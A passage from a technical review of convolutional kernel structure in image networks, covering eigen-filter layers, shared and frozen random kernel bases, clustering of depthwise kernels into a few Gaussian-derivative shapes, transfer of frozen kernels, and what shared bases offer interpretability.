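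Which kernels a random basis loses depends on the draw. The share of the flat average that three random patterns can reproduce has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and about one draw in eight reproduces less than a tenth of it. But a random basis almost never loses a pattern completely, whereas the three highest-frequency cosines, with which VGG16 did badly, cannot respond to a flat area at all.

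A kernel that a basis can form may still be hard to learn. Nine random basis kernels usually overlap heavily, so some directions need much larger coefficients than others, typically by a factor of around 40. Gradient descent on the coefficients then moves the learned kernel over a thousand times as far along the easiest direction as along the hardest. Making the basis kernels orthonormal removes this problem, and using many more than nine random ones reduces it.

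### Eigen-filters for each input channel

A network can also learn its patterns. Yu, Scheidegger and McKelvey (2024), in *Building efficient CNNs using Depthwise Convolutional Eigen-Filters (DeCEF)*, started by measuring how many patterns trained kernels need. They analysed each input channel separately:

1. Take the kernels that link the channel to all the output channels, and flatten each into nine numbers.
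2. Compute the singular value decomposition of these kernels, without subtracting their mean. It gives nine patterns and nine singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ₉.
3. Count the singular values that are at least 0.3 times σ₁. This count is the channel's effective rank.

For a whole layer, they average each ratio σᵢ/σ₁ over the input channels and count the averages that reach 0.3.

A pattern counts toward the effective rank if its singular value is at least 0.3 times the largest. Energy is proportional to the square of the singular value, so such a pattern has at least 9% of the first pattern's energy. By this rule, the survey's pooled ratios would give an effective rank of 6. An untrained channel with 128 outputs would have a rank of 9, because its smallest singular value is typically about 0.58 times its largest.

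The rule can discard much of the energy. If the other eight patterns each have just under 9% of the first one's energy, the effective rank is 1, although those eight together hold 42% of the total.

In trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks, the effective rank tends to fall with depth, as the entropy does in the survey. Yu and colleagues also mention architectures in which the effective rank first rises, then drops quickly.

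They used this finding to design a layer with fewer weights, in which each input channel has its own r patterns, called eigen-filters. The kernel from input channel k to output channel j is

kernel(j, k) = Σₘ a(j, k, m) × u(k, m), with m running from 1 to r

Here u(k, m) is an eigen-filter and a(j, k, m) is its coefficient. All output channels share the eigen-filters of input channel k. With r = 9, the layer can form the same kernels as an ordinary convolution. With r = 1, it is a depthwise convolution followed by a 1×1 layer.

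An ordinary layer with 128 input and 128 output channels has 128 × 128 × 9 = 147,456 weights. At rank 4, the eigen-filters take 128 × 9 × 4 = 4,608 weights and the coefficients take 128 × 128 × 4 = 65,536, for a total of 70,144. Computation also falls by about half.

Training starts from random orthonormal eigen-filters and adjusts them together with the coefficients. A penalty keeps the eigen-filters close to orthonormal. Yu and colleagues set the ranks in advance with one of two rules. "Linear decay" lowers the rank steadily from nine towards one. "Logarithmic decay" sets the rank of layer l, counting from 1, to 8/log₂(l + 1), rounded down. This gives eight eigen-filters in the first layer, four in the third, two from the sixth and one from the sixteenth.

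The table shows ImageNet accuracy in per cent. HRNet-W18-C is a classifier that keeps high-resolution arrays throughout the network.

| Network | Ordinary | Linear decay | Logarithmic decay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 76.47 | 76.61 | 76.46 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.81 | 74.85 | 74.40 |
| HRNet-W18-C | 77.00 | 76.17 | 75.11 |

In ResNet-50, logarithmic decay reduces the number of weights from 25.6 million to 16.6 million. An ordinary ResNet-50 has about 11.3 million weights in its 3×3 kernels, so the reduction removes about four fifths of those and leaves about two learned numbers per kernel. HRNet-W18-C shrinks further, from 21.3 million to 7.1 million weights, and loses almost two points of accuracy.

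On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-32 with eigen-filters reached 92.45% with 148,000 weights, against 92.49% for the ordinary version with 467,000. A wider eigen-filter version reached 93.64% with 311,000 weights, so adding channels raised accuracy more than adding patterns did, and took fewer weights. The ordinary networks' figures come from earlier publications, and differences in training may affect the comparison. Yu and colleagues list published accuracies for ResNet-50 versions from 74.93% to 76.47%, a much wider range than the differences in the ResNet-50 row.

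ResNet50 lost about 4.5 points with three fixed cosine patterns in every 3×3 layer. The networks of Yu and colleagues, which use learned eigen-filters, lost far less, but they also keep more patterns in the early layers, fit the patterns to each input channel and train from scratch. Any of these differences could explain the smaller loss.

### Trained and random eigen-filters at equal rank

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the eigen-filters need training. They froze the filters in the last block of ResNet-32 at their random orthonormal starting values and trained the coefficients as usual. They varied the rank from 1 to 9 and ran each setting ten times on CIFAR-10.

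Below rank 5, the frozen eigen-filters gave lower accuracy than trained ones. The span argument predicts this, because four random patterns keep on average only 44% of a kernel's energy. Training the eigen-filters does add learned weights, but at 128 channels and rank 4 they make up only 4,608 of the 70,144 total.

The test probably understates the harm from a poor basis. It changes only one block, so the other layers can compensate. Each input channel also has its own random patterns, so different channels lose different kernels, whereas a single random basis for the whole layer would lose the same kernels in every channel.

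### Bases that a whole layer shares

Five learned patterns can be enough even when all input channels share them. *PENNI* (Li, Hanson and colleagues, 2020) gives all the kernels in a layer one common basis. It starts from a trained network, keeps the five leading patterns in each 3×3 layer, and then retrains the patterns and the coefficients in turn.

ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet went from 76.13% to 76.20%. On CIFAR-10, VGG16 went from 93.49% to 93.14% and ResNet56 from 93.57% to 94.00%. The small gains may come from the additional training. In VGG16, using more than four patterns brought little further improvement. Li and colleagues then also remove most of the coefficients, which accounts for most of their savings.

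*BasisConv* (Tayyab and Mahalanobis, 2019) shares full filters instead of 3×3 kernels. A layer first applies basis filters that each span all its input channels, and a 1×1 layer then combines the results into the output channels. With 256 input channels, each basis filter has 2,304 weights, so a complete basis would need 2,304 filters instead of the nine that suffice for 3×3 kernels.

Learned and random bases were tested on CIFAR-100. The learned bases kept only the leading patterns from trained networks, and the coefficients were retrained. The random bases were orthonormal and frozen, and the networks using them were trained from scratch.

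| Network | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Learned basis (%) | Random basis (%) | Weight reduction, learned basis | Weight reduction, random basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 43.9 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 13.4 times | 7.2 times |
| VGG16 | 68.7 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 17.8 times | 7.9 times |

The random bases performed almost as well as the learned ones, but with about twice as many learned coefficients. This is only a rough measure of how much worse a random basis is, because the learned bases benefited from a trained starting point, while the random ones had an additional normalisation step.

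### Frozen random kernels with learned mixing

In *The Power of Linear Combinations*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) tested how well random kernels can work by freezing every kernel larger than 1×1 at its random starting values and training everything else.

On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, ResNet-101, Wide-ResNet-50x2 and MobileNet v2 lost 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points. Other networks, such as ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, lost at least 16 points. On ImageNet, ResNet-18 lost 35.3 points, while the rest lost between 3.2 and 8.2.

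The networks with small losses have a 1×1 layer after each spatial convolution. If nothing comes between the two layers, they act as a single convolution:

output(i) = Σⱼ w(i, j) × (F(j) ⋆ x) = (Σⱼ w(i, j) × F(j)) ⋆ x

F(j) is a frozen full filter, x is the input and w(i, j) is a learned weight. Learning the 1×1 layer therefore means learning combinations of random filters. Ordinary networks normalise the filters' outputs and set negative values to zero before the 1×1 layer, so the formula only approximates them.

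To study the mixing by itself, Gavrikov and Keuper replaced each spatial convolution with a layer of random filters followed directly by a 1×1 layer. The expansion factor E is the number of random filters per output channel. After training, the two layers can be merged into one ordinary convolution.

Each random filter in this design is a full filter, with 3×3 weights for each of the c input channels, so forming every full filter takes at least 9c of them, not nine. The layer has c output channels and Ec random filters, so E must be at least 9. When E is smaller, the random filters reproduce on average E/9 of a filter's energy.

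The table shows ImageNet accuracy for ResNet-18d, a variant of ResNet-18 without kernels larger than 3×3. Each figure comes from one run. The second and third columns are calculated for equal numbers of input and output channels.

| Expansion E | Energy that random filters can reproduce | Mixing weights relative to an ordinary layer | Frozen random filters (%) | Trained filters (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
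| No mixing layer | – | – | 37.85 | 72.60 |
| 1 | 11% | 0.1 | 61.28 | 71.82 |
| 8 | 89% | 0.9 | 71.30 | 71.88 |
| 64 | 100% | 7 | 72.46 | 71.94 |
| 128 | 100% | 14 | 72.31 | – |

At E = 8, the frozen network learns almost as many weights in these layers as the ordinary one and scores 1.3 points lower. It matches the ordinary one only when it has several times as many learned weights. Random filters are therefore a workable substitute for trained ones in this network, but they don't reduce the computation needed for training.

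Accuracy also improves beyond E = 9, even though the random filters can already form any 3×3 kernel at that point. The uneven learning speeds of overlapping kernels could explain this. The fastest and slowest directions differ in speed by a factor of about 49 at E = 16, but only about 3 at E = 128.

On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer ResNet with frozen filters and E = 128 did slightly better than the ordinary network, with 91.89% against 91.60%. On CIFAR-100 it was ahead by 0.47 points, which is within the variation between runs, and on two easier datasets the two networks did equally well. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that frozen filters prevent overfitting.

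Frozen random filters compare less favourably with trained ones in more realistic layers. With E = 64 and nothing between the two layers, frozen filters reached 91.71% on CIFAR-10 and trained ones 91.18%. With only normalisation in between, the figures were 91.50% and 91.06%. Trained filters were more accurate when negative values were also removed, at 94.72% against 93.26%, and when negative values were removed without normalisation. In this test, random filters were therefore more accurate only if the 1×1 layer also received negative values, and in those designs trained filters do worse than an ordinary network.

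The mixing also rebuilds smooth patterns from the random ones. As E increases, one filter in the first layer changes from noise into a square green blob and then into something like a Gaussian. The entropy of the first layer's combined kernels falls until it is slightly below the ordinary network's. In the last layer, the combined kernels remain more varied than the ordinary ones, though accuracy is similar. Training therefore seems to favour smooth patterns in the first layer, whichever basis it starts from, while the strong concentration in the last layer is not necessary for good accuracy.

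### Why width helps

Frozen filters can match trained ones without any expansion (E = 1) if the network is wide or deep enough. Frozen and trained versions of the 20-layer ResNet reach the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the first layers have about 128 channels instead of the usual 16. The two versions also reach the same accuracy when the network is deepened to around 260 layers.

The span argument cannot explain this. Widening a layer adds random filters, but it also multiplies the number of weights in each filter by the same factor, so the random filters can reproduce only a ninth of a typical full filter's energy at both 16 and 128 channels.

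Spare capacity is a more likely explanation. A frozen layer with 128 channels learns 128 × 128 = 16,384 mixing weights, seven times as many as an ordinary 3×3 layer with 16 channels. CIFAR-10 is easy for a network that size, so many different sets of filters may work equally well. If so, random filters should need more channels to catch up on harder tasks.

Depthwise networks recombine kernels differently. Each channel has only one spatial kernel, but an earlier 1×1 layer can copy a signal into nine channels with different random kernels, and a later 1×1 layer can combine the results. Again, this is exact only if nothing comes between the layers. In *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025), ResNets of this type lost little accuracy when their depthwise kernels stayed random. The random kernels worked best when they were uncorrelated, and not every fixed set did well. For example, if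 all the channels had the same kernel, mixing them could only produce multiples of it.

### Larger kernels

Gavrikov and Keuper repeated the CIFAR-10 test with 5×5, 7×7 and 9×9 kernels and found that frozen random kernels fell further behind trained ones as kernel size increased, but that more mixing closed the gap again.

Part of the reason is that larger kernels have more dimensions. With equal numbers of input and output channels, the random filters can be combined into any 3×3 kernel once E reaches 9, but 5×5, 7×7 and 9×9 kernels require E to reach 25, 49 and 81, respectively.

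Large trained kernels vary mostly in the weights near the centre and hardly at all in the outer ones. Combinations of kernels with independent random weights vary equally at every position. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that such combinations cannot form sharp patterns. But a combination of enough random kernels can form any pattern, so the difficulty must lie in having too few kernels or in training.

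They expect better starting values to close much of the gap. Experiments by Trockman and colleagues support this, since a suitable covariance helped frozen 9×9 kernels but not 3×3 ones.

### Does the basis matter?

Networks can reach good accuracy with frozen random kernels, so the patterns that PCA finds may be a by-product of training, with no special value for recognising images. Another possible reading of these results is that a good basis does help, but the benefit is noticeable only when the network has few patterns to choose from.

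The evidence favours the second reading. Random kernels do well when there are many of them, when the network is wide, or when it learns additional mixing weights. They do worse than trained patterns when the rank is below 5, and worse than derivatives in Kobayashi's six-pattern test. The choice of patterns clearly matters in a small set, since VGG16 did far better with the three lowest-frequency cosine patterns than with the three highest.

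Some results suggest that more than the kernels' span matters. *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters* (2024) describes depthwise networks with 16 fixed kernels, in which edge filters outperformed random ones. Sixteen random 3×3 kernels would almost surely span all nine dimensions, so with that many kernels the edge filters' advantage would have to come from something other than span, such as easier training or operations between the layers.

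Even with a complete basis, the choice of patterns can matter if there is an operation between the depthwise and 1×1 layers. Guth and Ménard propose a network whose frozen depthwise filters are the shared eigenvectors they found in trained networks. A nonlinear step immediately follows these filters, so the next 1×1 layer cannot combine the eigenvectors into other kernels. Trying random filters in this network would be a stricter test than trying them in networks where the 1×1 layer mixes the filter outputs directly.

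It is less clear whether derivatives are better than other sensible patterns. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters from the "master key filters hypothesis"* (2025) reports that ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, a modern depthwise network, reached 82.70% accuracy on ImageNet with eight frozen shapes taken from trained networks, the same as when it was fully trained. With eight idealised shapes from scale-space theory, the mathematics of smoothing and differentiating images, it reached 82.55%, so idealised shapes can replace learned ones almost without loss. But the accuracy did not come from the eight shapes alone, because the experimenters chose the shape for each channel by examining a trained network and started the other weights from a pretrained model.

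*DCFNet* (Qiu, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to distinguishing between the two readings. It compares different bases in the same kind of layer, including random patterns, principal components and Fourier–Bessel patterns, which are waves on a disk ordered by frequency. Low-frequency Fourier–Bessel patterns gave the best results, although random patterns sometimes did well.

A decisive test for 3×3 kernels would train the same network at every basis size from one to nine, using cosines, Gaussian derivatives, principal components from another trained network, and several random draws. All the patterns would be orthonormal, and all layers would share one basis. The number of learned coefficients, the spread of the starting kernels, the training schedule and the computation would be the same for every family. If the choice of basis matters, random patterns should be less accurate than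 the others at small sizes and catch up by nine; otherwise, all the families should have about the same accuracy at each size.

Adding a learned basis of the same size would test whether derivatives are special. With three patterns, for example, one could measure the share of the learned basis's energy that lies in the span of the average and the two gradients. For a random basis, this share would average one third. A share near 100% over many runs would mean that training settles on these patterns, while a much lower share at equal accuracy would mean that other patterns work just as well.

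## What few dimensions imply about the variety of learned kernels

When a few principal components carry most of the variance, most kernels are close to weighted sums of a few patterns. This does not imply that kernels come in a few types, with most being near-copies of a handful of shapes. Separate evidence supports such types in depthwise networks, but it is weaker than its headline percentages make it seem. Nor does it follow that networks detect only a few kinds of thing, because what a network detects depends largely on how its layers combine channels, which a PCA of single kernels ignores.

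### Many shapes in few dimensions

Let Gx and Gy be the left–right and top–bottom gradients, scaled to unit length. The kernel cos φ × Gx + sin φ × Gy responds most strongly to brightness that changes in the direction φ. At 45 degrees it is a multiple of

```
 2   1   0
 1   0  −1
 0  −1  −2
```

Weighted sums of two patterns, a horizontal and a vertical gradient, provide edge detectors at every orientation. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) uses the formula for these sums to explain how a network whose kernels contain only these two gradients could still respond to slanted edges.

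The variance ratios from PCA don't show how many different kernels a collection contains. A collection of gradients at every angle, all equally common, gives the same two equal ratios as a collection of only three gradients, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, each repeated equally often. In both collections, the average kernel is zero and the variance is the same in every direction within the plane.

The number of different kernel shapes that can fit in a space grows quickly with its number of dimensions. If two kernels count as different when the angle between them is at least 20 degrees, a plane can hold 18 different kernels, while a five-dimensional space can hold at least 370.

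A principal component need not have the shape of any kernel in the collection. Suppose a collection of three-cell kernels contains only the differences between neighbouring cells, (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1), in equal numbers and with both signs. PCA returns the second difference (1, −2, 1), with 75% of the variance, and the centred gradient (1, 0, −1), with 25%, although the collection contains neither. Real networks also have off-centre difference kernels, which account for four of the eight shapes that Lindeberg and colleagues modelled.

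Finding types of kernels requires looking at how the kernels are distributed within the space, for example at gaps between groups or at the spikes in some of Gavrikov and Keuper's coefficient plots.

### Sorting millions of depthwise kernels

Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, looked for types in depthwise networks trained on ImageNet. They collected over a million 5×5 kernels and over a million 7×7 kernels, and treated each size separately:

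1. Subtract from each kernel its own mean weight and scale the result to unit length. Adding a constant to all the weights, or multiplying them by a positive number, then makes no difference.
2. Train an autoencoder that compresses each kernel into a single number between 0 and 1 and reconstructs the kernel from it.
3. Decode 500 evenly spaced numbers, look at the resulting kernels, and label by hand the intervals where they look alike.
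4. Compare every trained kernel with 10,000 decoded ones. The kernel gets the label of its best match if their cosine similarity (the dot product after step 1) is above 0.7 for 7×7 kernels or 0.8 for 5×5 kernels.

This gave ten main labels, one for each sign of five shapes: a central bump, a cross, a horizontal gradient, a vertical gradient and a second derivative. Babaiee and colleagues model the bump as a difference of Gaussians, a narrow one minus a wider one, and the gradients and second derivative as derivatives of that function.

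The share of labeled kernels varies widely between networks. All the networks in the table were trained on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet set.

| Network | Kernel size | Kernels with a label (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 7×7 | 97.3 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 7×7 | 95.2 |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 7×7 | 82.1 |
| HorNet Tiny | 7×7 | 80.7 |
| ConvMixer, 32 layers | 7×7 | 56.7 |
| MogaNet XLarge | 7×7 | 55.3 |
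| MobileNetV3 Large | 5×5 | 87.1 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 5×5 | 73.8 |

Chance cannot explain such figures for 7×7 kernels, because fewer than one in a thousand kernels with independent random weights would come close enough to any of the 10,000 decoded ones.

However, the threshold is too loose to show whether the kernels form distinct types or vary continuously. A kernel with a similarity of 0.7 has only 49% of its energy in the matching shape. A gradient halfway between horizontal and vertical has a similarity of 0.707 to each, just enough for a label. So if a network had gradients at every angle in equal numbers, the method would sort all of them into four types. With the stricter 5×5 threshold, it would sort about 82% of them. The high percentages show that the kernels lie close to a few families of shapes, but not that there are gaps between the families.

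Babaiee and colleagues found more direct evidence of gaps in ConvNeXt's 7×7 kernels. They plotted the kernels' coefficients on the first three principal components, and the points formed distinct clumps. PCA can therefore help reveal types of kernels if one looks at the coefficients instead of the ratios. But the plot covers one family of networks, and they did not measure how empty the space between the clumps is.

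They also report that more accurate models generally have a larger share of kernels that fit a label, and suggest a link with generalisation. Their figures within single model families show the opposite. ConvNeXt V2 Huge is more accurate than ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, at 86.3% against 83.0%, but has a smaller share of labelled kernels. The share also falls from the smallest to the largest HorNet. More training data seems to raise the share. A version of ConvNeXt V2 Huge that also trained on the larger ImageNet set, with about 22,000 classes, had labels for 92.4% of its kernels, although it also used larger images.

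The types are not an automatic result of training a depthwise network. When Babaiee and colleagues trained a ConvMixer on CIFAR-10, or on only ten ImageNet classes without regularisation, they saw no clear patterns in its kernels. Even within well-trained networks, some layers differ:

- In ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, crosses become more common with depth and make up nearly all of the common shapes in the last layer.
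- One layer of HorNet Tiny has almost no kernels that fit a label, for reasons the researchers could not find.
- One 5×5 layer of EfficientNet-B4 has many solid squares pushed into a corner of the grid. They suspect that the small grid has no room for a larger centred block. But this layer also moves its kernels two pixels at a time, so the border effect that Alsallakh and colleagues found in ResNet-18 could be another cause.

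In a further test, a ConvMixer's kernels were started from the labelled shapes. After 50 passes through ImageNet, 96.0% of the kernels fitted a label, compared with 56.7% from random starts, and accuracy was 69.0% instead of 66.4%. Training evidently leaves such kernels mostly in place, but this does not show that it would move other kernels toward the labelled shapes. The accuracy gain is based on one run from each type of start.

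### Why ordinary 3×3 kernels are a harder case

Babaiee and colleagues saw no recognisable types in random samples of kernels from VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, though they judged this by eye. Ordinary kernels in these networks are mostly 3×3, so the contrast with depthwise networks is partly due to kernel size.

Kernel size also affects the method, as the autoencoder fitted 3×3 kernels poorly. Removing the mean weight from a 3×3 kernel leaves only eight dimensions, so a random kernel exceeds a similarity of 0.7 with any given shape about 1.8% of the time. Ten shapes could therefore match up to 18% of random kernels.

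For the 3×3 kernels of MobileNetV3, Babaiee and colleagues switched to k-means, which divides a collection into a preset number of groups. They set the number to ten and again found bumps and gradients. But k-means would also divide a smooth cloud of kernels into ten groups, and the average shapes of those groups would probably look like the cloud's main components. The evidence that 3×3 kernels vary along a few dimensions is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they fall into a few types.

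There is also reason to expect purer shapes in depthwise layers. Each channel's only spatial filter in such a layer is a single kernel, and every later use of the channel depends on it. An ordinary layer applies a separate kernel to each channel for every output.

Suppose a layer must produce the outputs Gx ⋆ a + Gy ⋆ b and Gx ⋆ a − Gy ⋆ b from two signals a and b. If the layer receives a and b as separate channels, its kernels are pure gradients. If it receives a + b and a − b instead, an ordinary layer can produce the same outputs with the diagonal kernels ½(Gx + Gy) and ½(Gx − Gy). Both work equally well, so this task does not favour the pure gradients. A two-channel depthwise layer cannot use the mixed inputs, because it would need both diagonal kernels on the same channel. It can produce the two outputs only if earlier layers have already separated a from b.

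This argument omits the nonlinear steps between layers. A fair experiment would be to train ordinary and depthwise networks with the same kernel size on the same images and apply the same clustering test to both.

### Frozen kernels in new networks

If different networks learn the same kernel shapes, one network's kernels should work in another. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee and colleagues propose that some sets of kernels suit visual data in general, and that depthwise kernels tend towards them whatever the dataset, task or architecture.

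In one test, researchers divided ImageNet into man-made and natural classes. They trained a ConvNeXt Tiny on the man-made classes, copied its depthwise kernels into a new network, froze them, and trained the rest of the new network on the natural classes.

| Depthwise kernels | Accuracy on natural classes (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Trained on the natural classes | 86.9 |
| Copied from the man-made network | 86.9 |
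| Copied, then shuffled across layers | 86.2 |
| First three layers' kernels, repeated in all the others | 86.9 |

Moving the kernels to different positions in the network hardly matters if the other weights can adapt. Those other weights make up nearly the whole network. ConvNeXt Tiny's 6,624 depthwise kernels contain about 325,000 weights, just over 1% of its 28 million.

A ResNet50 kept 92.5% of its accuracy in a version of this test that transferred all 49 of its convolution layers. Transferring these layers also froze the network's channel mixing, so the larger loss of accuracy does not show that ordinary kernels are more specialised than depthwise ones.

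Tests across datasets used a smaller network, ConvNeXt Femto. The baseline for each target dataset was a network with frozen kernels from an earlier run on that same dataset. The table gives the percentage accuracy for two targets, photographs of food and photographs of pets.

| Source of the frozen kernels | Training images in the source | Food | Pets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 1.2 million | 87.6 | 56.0 |
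| Food | 75,000 | 87.3 | 61.9 |
| Sketches | 50,000 | 86.1 | 63.9 |
| Pets | 4,000 | 78.2 | 52.4 |
| Flowers | 2,000 | 79.1 | 45.2 |

Using kernels learned from hand-drawn sketches instead of pet images improved pet recognition by 11.5 points. Larger source datasets generally gave better kernels, even when their subject matter was very different from the target's. This is hard to explain if kernels specialise in the objects in their training set.

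It also conflicts with the strongest version of the hypothesis, that training leads to the same kernels regardless of the dataset. If that were true, the source of the kernels would not matter, yet kernels from pets lower the score on food by nine points. The results fit a weaker claim, that kernels become more generally useful as the amount and variety of training data grow.

None of these experiments includes frozen random kernels, which can also do well when a network learns to mix them.

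### Eight shapes as discrete Gaussian derivatives

*The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* describes the search that produced the eight shared shapes. The search started with candidate shapes from an autoencoder and replaced every 7×7 kernel of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with the closest candidate. It then repeatedly dropped the candidate whose removal reduced accuracy least. Accuracy stayed stable until eight were left.

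Lindeberg and colleagues then modelled the eight shapes with formulas. They start from a version of the Gaussian for whole-number positions,

T(n; σ) = e^(−σ²) × Iₙ(σ²)

where Iₙ is a modified Bessel function. Multiplying a horizontal and a vertical copy gives a two-dimensional bump, and subtracting shifted copies of the bump gives derivatives. The table shows the models and how many of the network's 6,624 kernels use each.

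| Shape | Model | Kernels | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four off-centre gradients | Difference between neighbouring cells of a narrow bump | 674 | 10% |
| Left–right gradient | Centred difference of a wider bump | 154 | 2% |
| Top–bottom gradient | Centred difference of a wider bump | 705 | 11% |
| Sharpening kernel | Original signal minus a multiple of its smoothed second derivatives | 915 | 14% |
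| Bump | Gaussian | 4,176 | 63% |

Nearly two thirds of the kernels are therefore bumps. Centred top–bottom gradients outnumber left–right ones by more than four to one, so this network's kernels do not have the quarter-turn symmetry discussed earlier.

The most successful method for setting the widths matched each model's spatial spread to that of the learned shape. The researchers then put the models into the network and measured its ImageNet accuracy. The figures for trained networks are averages of three runs.

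| Depthwise kernels in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Trained normally | 82.79 |
| Eight learned shapes, frozen | 82.70 |
| Eight models, frozen | 82.55 |
| Eight models with trainable widths | 82.61 |
| Eight models put into a trained network, no retraining | 65.70 |

Replacing the trained kernels with the eight model shapes, without retraining, lowers accuracy by 17 points, so the shapes are not exact copies of the kernels. Training the rest of the network around them reduces the drop to a quarter of a point. Eight shapes are therefore enough for this network, at least when a trained network determines which channel gets which shape.

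Eight is also more a convenient count than a natural one. When the widths were trainable, the bumps had an average σ of about 0.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. Two bumps with widths of 0.3 and 1.3, one standard deviation either side of the average, have a cosine similarity of only about 0.6 after their means are removed. The earlier clustering test would not match them, yet here they count as the same shape. The two lists of shapes also differ. The list of eight has no cross, although crosses dominate the last layer of the same network.

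### Beyond the nine-cell grid

Symmetry leaves 3×3 components little freedom, so the shapes of 7×7 kernels are more informative. A 7×7 grid has room for rings, fine stripes and patterns that reach the edge, but the common shapes are still bumps and low-order derivatives. The small size of the 3×3 grid therefore doesn't fully explain why these shapes are common.

The shapes are also small. In the Gaussian model with σ = 0.6, about 95% of the bump's weight lies in the central nine cells. The left–right gradient is wider, with about 73% of its energy in those cells. Babaiee and colleagues found similar shapes in RepLKNet-XL, a network with 27×27 kernels, also confined to a small central area.

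Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *As large as it gets*, let kernels grow as large as the array they process. A convolution is equivalent to multiplying each spatial frequency of the input by a number. The researchers generated these numbers with a small auxiliary network, so a larger kernel did not need more learned weights. PCA on the kernels of a ResNet50 trained this way on ImageNet showed compact, well-localised patterns larger than 3×3.

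A 3×3 grid may therefore cut off the outer part of the kernels a network would otherwise learn. The compactness may come partly from the method, because an auxiliary network tends to generate numbers that vary smoothly with frequency, which makes the kernel compact.

### Few kernel shapes and many functions

Even if kernels did come in only a few types, a network could still detect a great variety of things. Suppose a layer has 256 input and 256 output channels, and every kernel is a weighted sum of the same five components. Each neuron's full filter then has 256 × 5 = 1,280 coefficients, compared with 256 × 9 = 2,304 weights without the restriction. All 256 full filters could still be perpendicular to one another, since that requires only 256 dimensions.

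A much stricter limit would allow each kernel only one of eight fixed shapes, always at the same strength. A neuron with 256 kernels would still have 8²⁵⁶, or about 10²³¹, possible full filters.

These figures count the possible combinations, not the ones that networks use. Tayyab and Mahalanobis compressed trained full filters and found that they are partly redundant too. But that is a separate redundancy in how channels combine, and the principal components of 3×3 kernels do not show it.

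One spatial pattern can serve different functions. For example, two neurons in the first layer can both use only the flat pattern but respond to different things. One that adds the averages of the red and green channels responds to brightness, while one that subtracts the green average from the red responds to reddish areas.

In deeper layers, the same patterns can express relations between parts of objects. If one channel responds to windows and another to wheels, a neuron could apply the top–bottom gradient to the window channel and its negative to the wheel channel. It would respond to windows above wheels, as on a car, although its kernels look like plain edge detectors.

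Measurements on a depthwise network agree with this. *Depthwise Convolution is All You Need for Learning Multiple Visual Domains* (2019) applies network dissection, which measures how well each channel's responses match labelled concepts in images. In three late layers of a 26-layer ResNet with depthwise convolutions, some depthwise channels matched parts or whole objects, while the 1×1 layers' channels matched only textures. Each depthwise kernel filters a single channel, and most of what that channel represents comes from earlier layers, so the depthwise kernels alone should not be credited with finding objects. The study shows that simple one-channel kernels are compatible with complex responses, but it did not sort the kernels into types, so it does not link particular shapes to particular concepts.

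In the transfer experiments of Babaiee and colleagues, freezing the 1×1 layers did much more harm than freezing the depthwise ones, which raises the question of whether the 1×1 layers hold the specialised knowledge. On food photographs, however, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 63.6% even when the frozen weights came from a network trained on the same photographs. Specialisation cannot explain that loss, because the subject had not changed. Babaiee and colleagues suspect that the remaining weights have trouble learning to work with frozen ones that developed alongside different weights.

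### What a reader of weights gains

Some researchers try to understand a network by inspecting its weights. For them, a shared basis makes an ordinary layer easier to describe. If the kernel from channel k to neuron j is a sum of patterns vₘ with coefficients c(j, k, m), the neuron's output, apart from its bias, is

output(j) = Σₘ vₘ ⋆ (Σₖ c(j, k, m) × x(k))

For each pattern, the neuron forms one weighted mixture of the input channels and applies the pattern to it, then adds up the results across patterns. With five patterns, the reader studies five lists of 256 coefficients instead of 256 small grids.

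Each list can be interpreted. The list for the flat pattern gives the channels whose presence anywhere nearby raises or lowers the output. The gradient lists give the channels that matter more on one side than on the other, and the second-difference lists give those that matter differently in the middle than in its surroundings. Using all nine cosine patterns would make the description exact and take only four more lists. The main benefit is having the same named patterns for every kernel.

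In the survey by Gavrikov and Keuper, the first five components leave about 13% of the variance of scaled kernels unexplained, and a particular neuron may depend on patterns outside those five. Comparing the neuron's output on real images with and without those patterns would test this directly. Like explained variance, the size of a coefficient is only a rough guide to importance, because a large coefficient has little effect on a channel whose values are nearly always close to zero.

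The basis does not show what the input channels represent. A gradient coefficient of 0.3 on channel 117 means little until one knows what makes that channel respond, which depends on all the earlier layers and the nonlinear steps between them. The basis also does not show why a neuron combines certain channels. Answering that requires looking for structure in the coefficient lists, such as groups of channels that recur together in many neurons.
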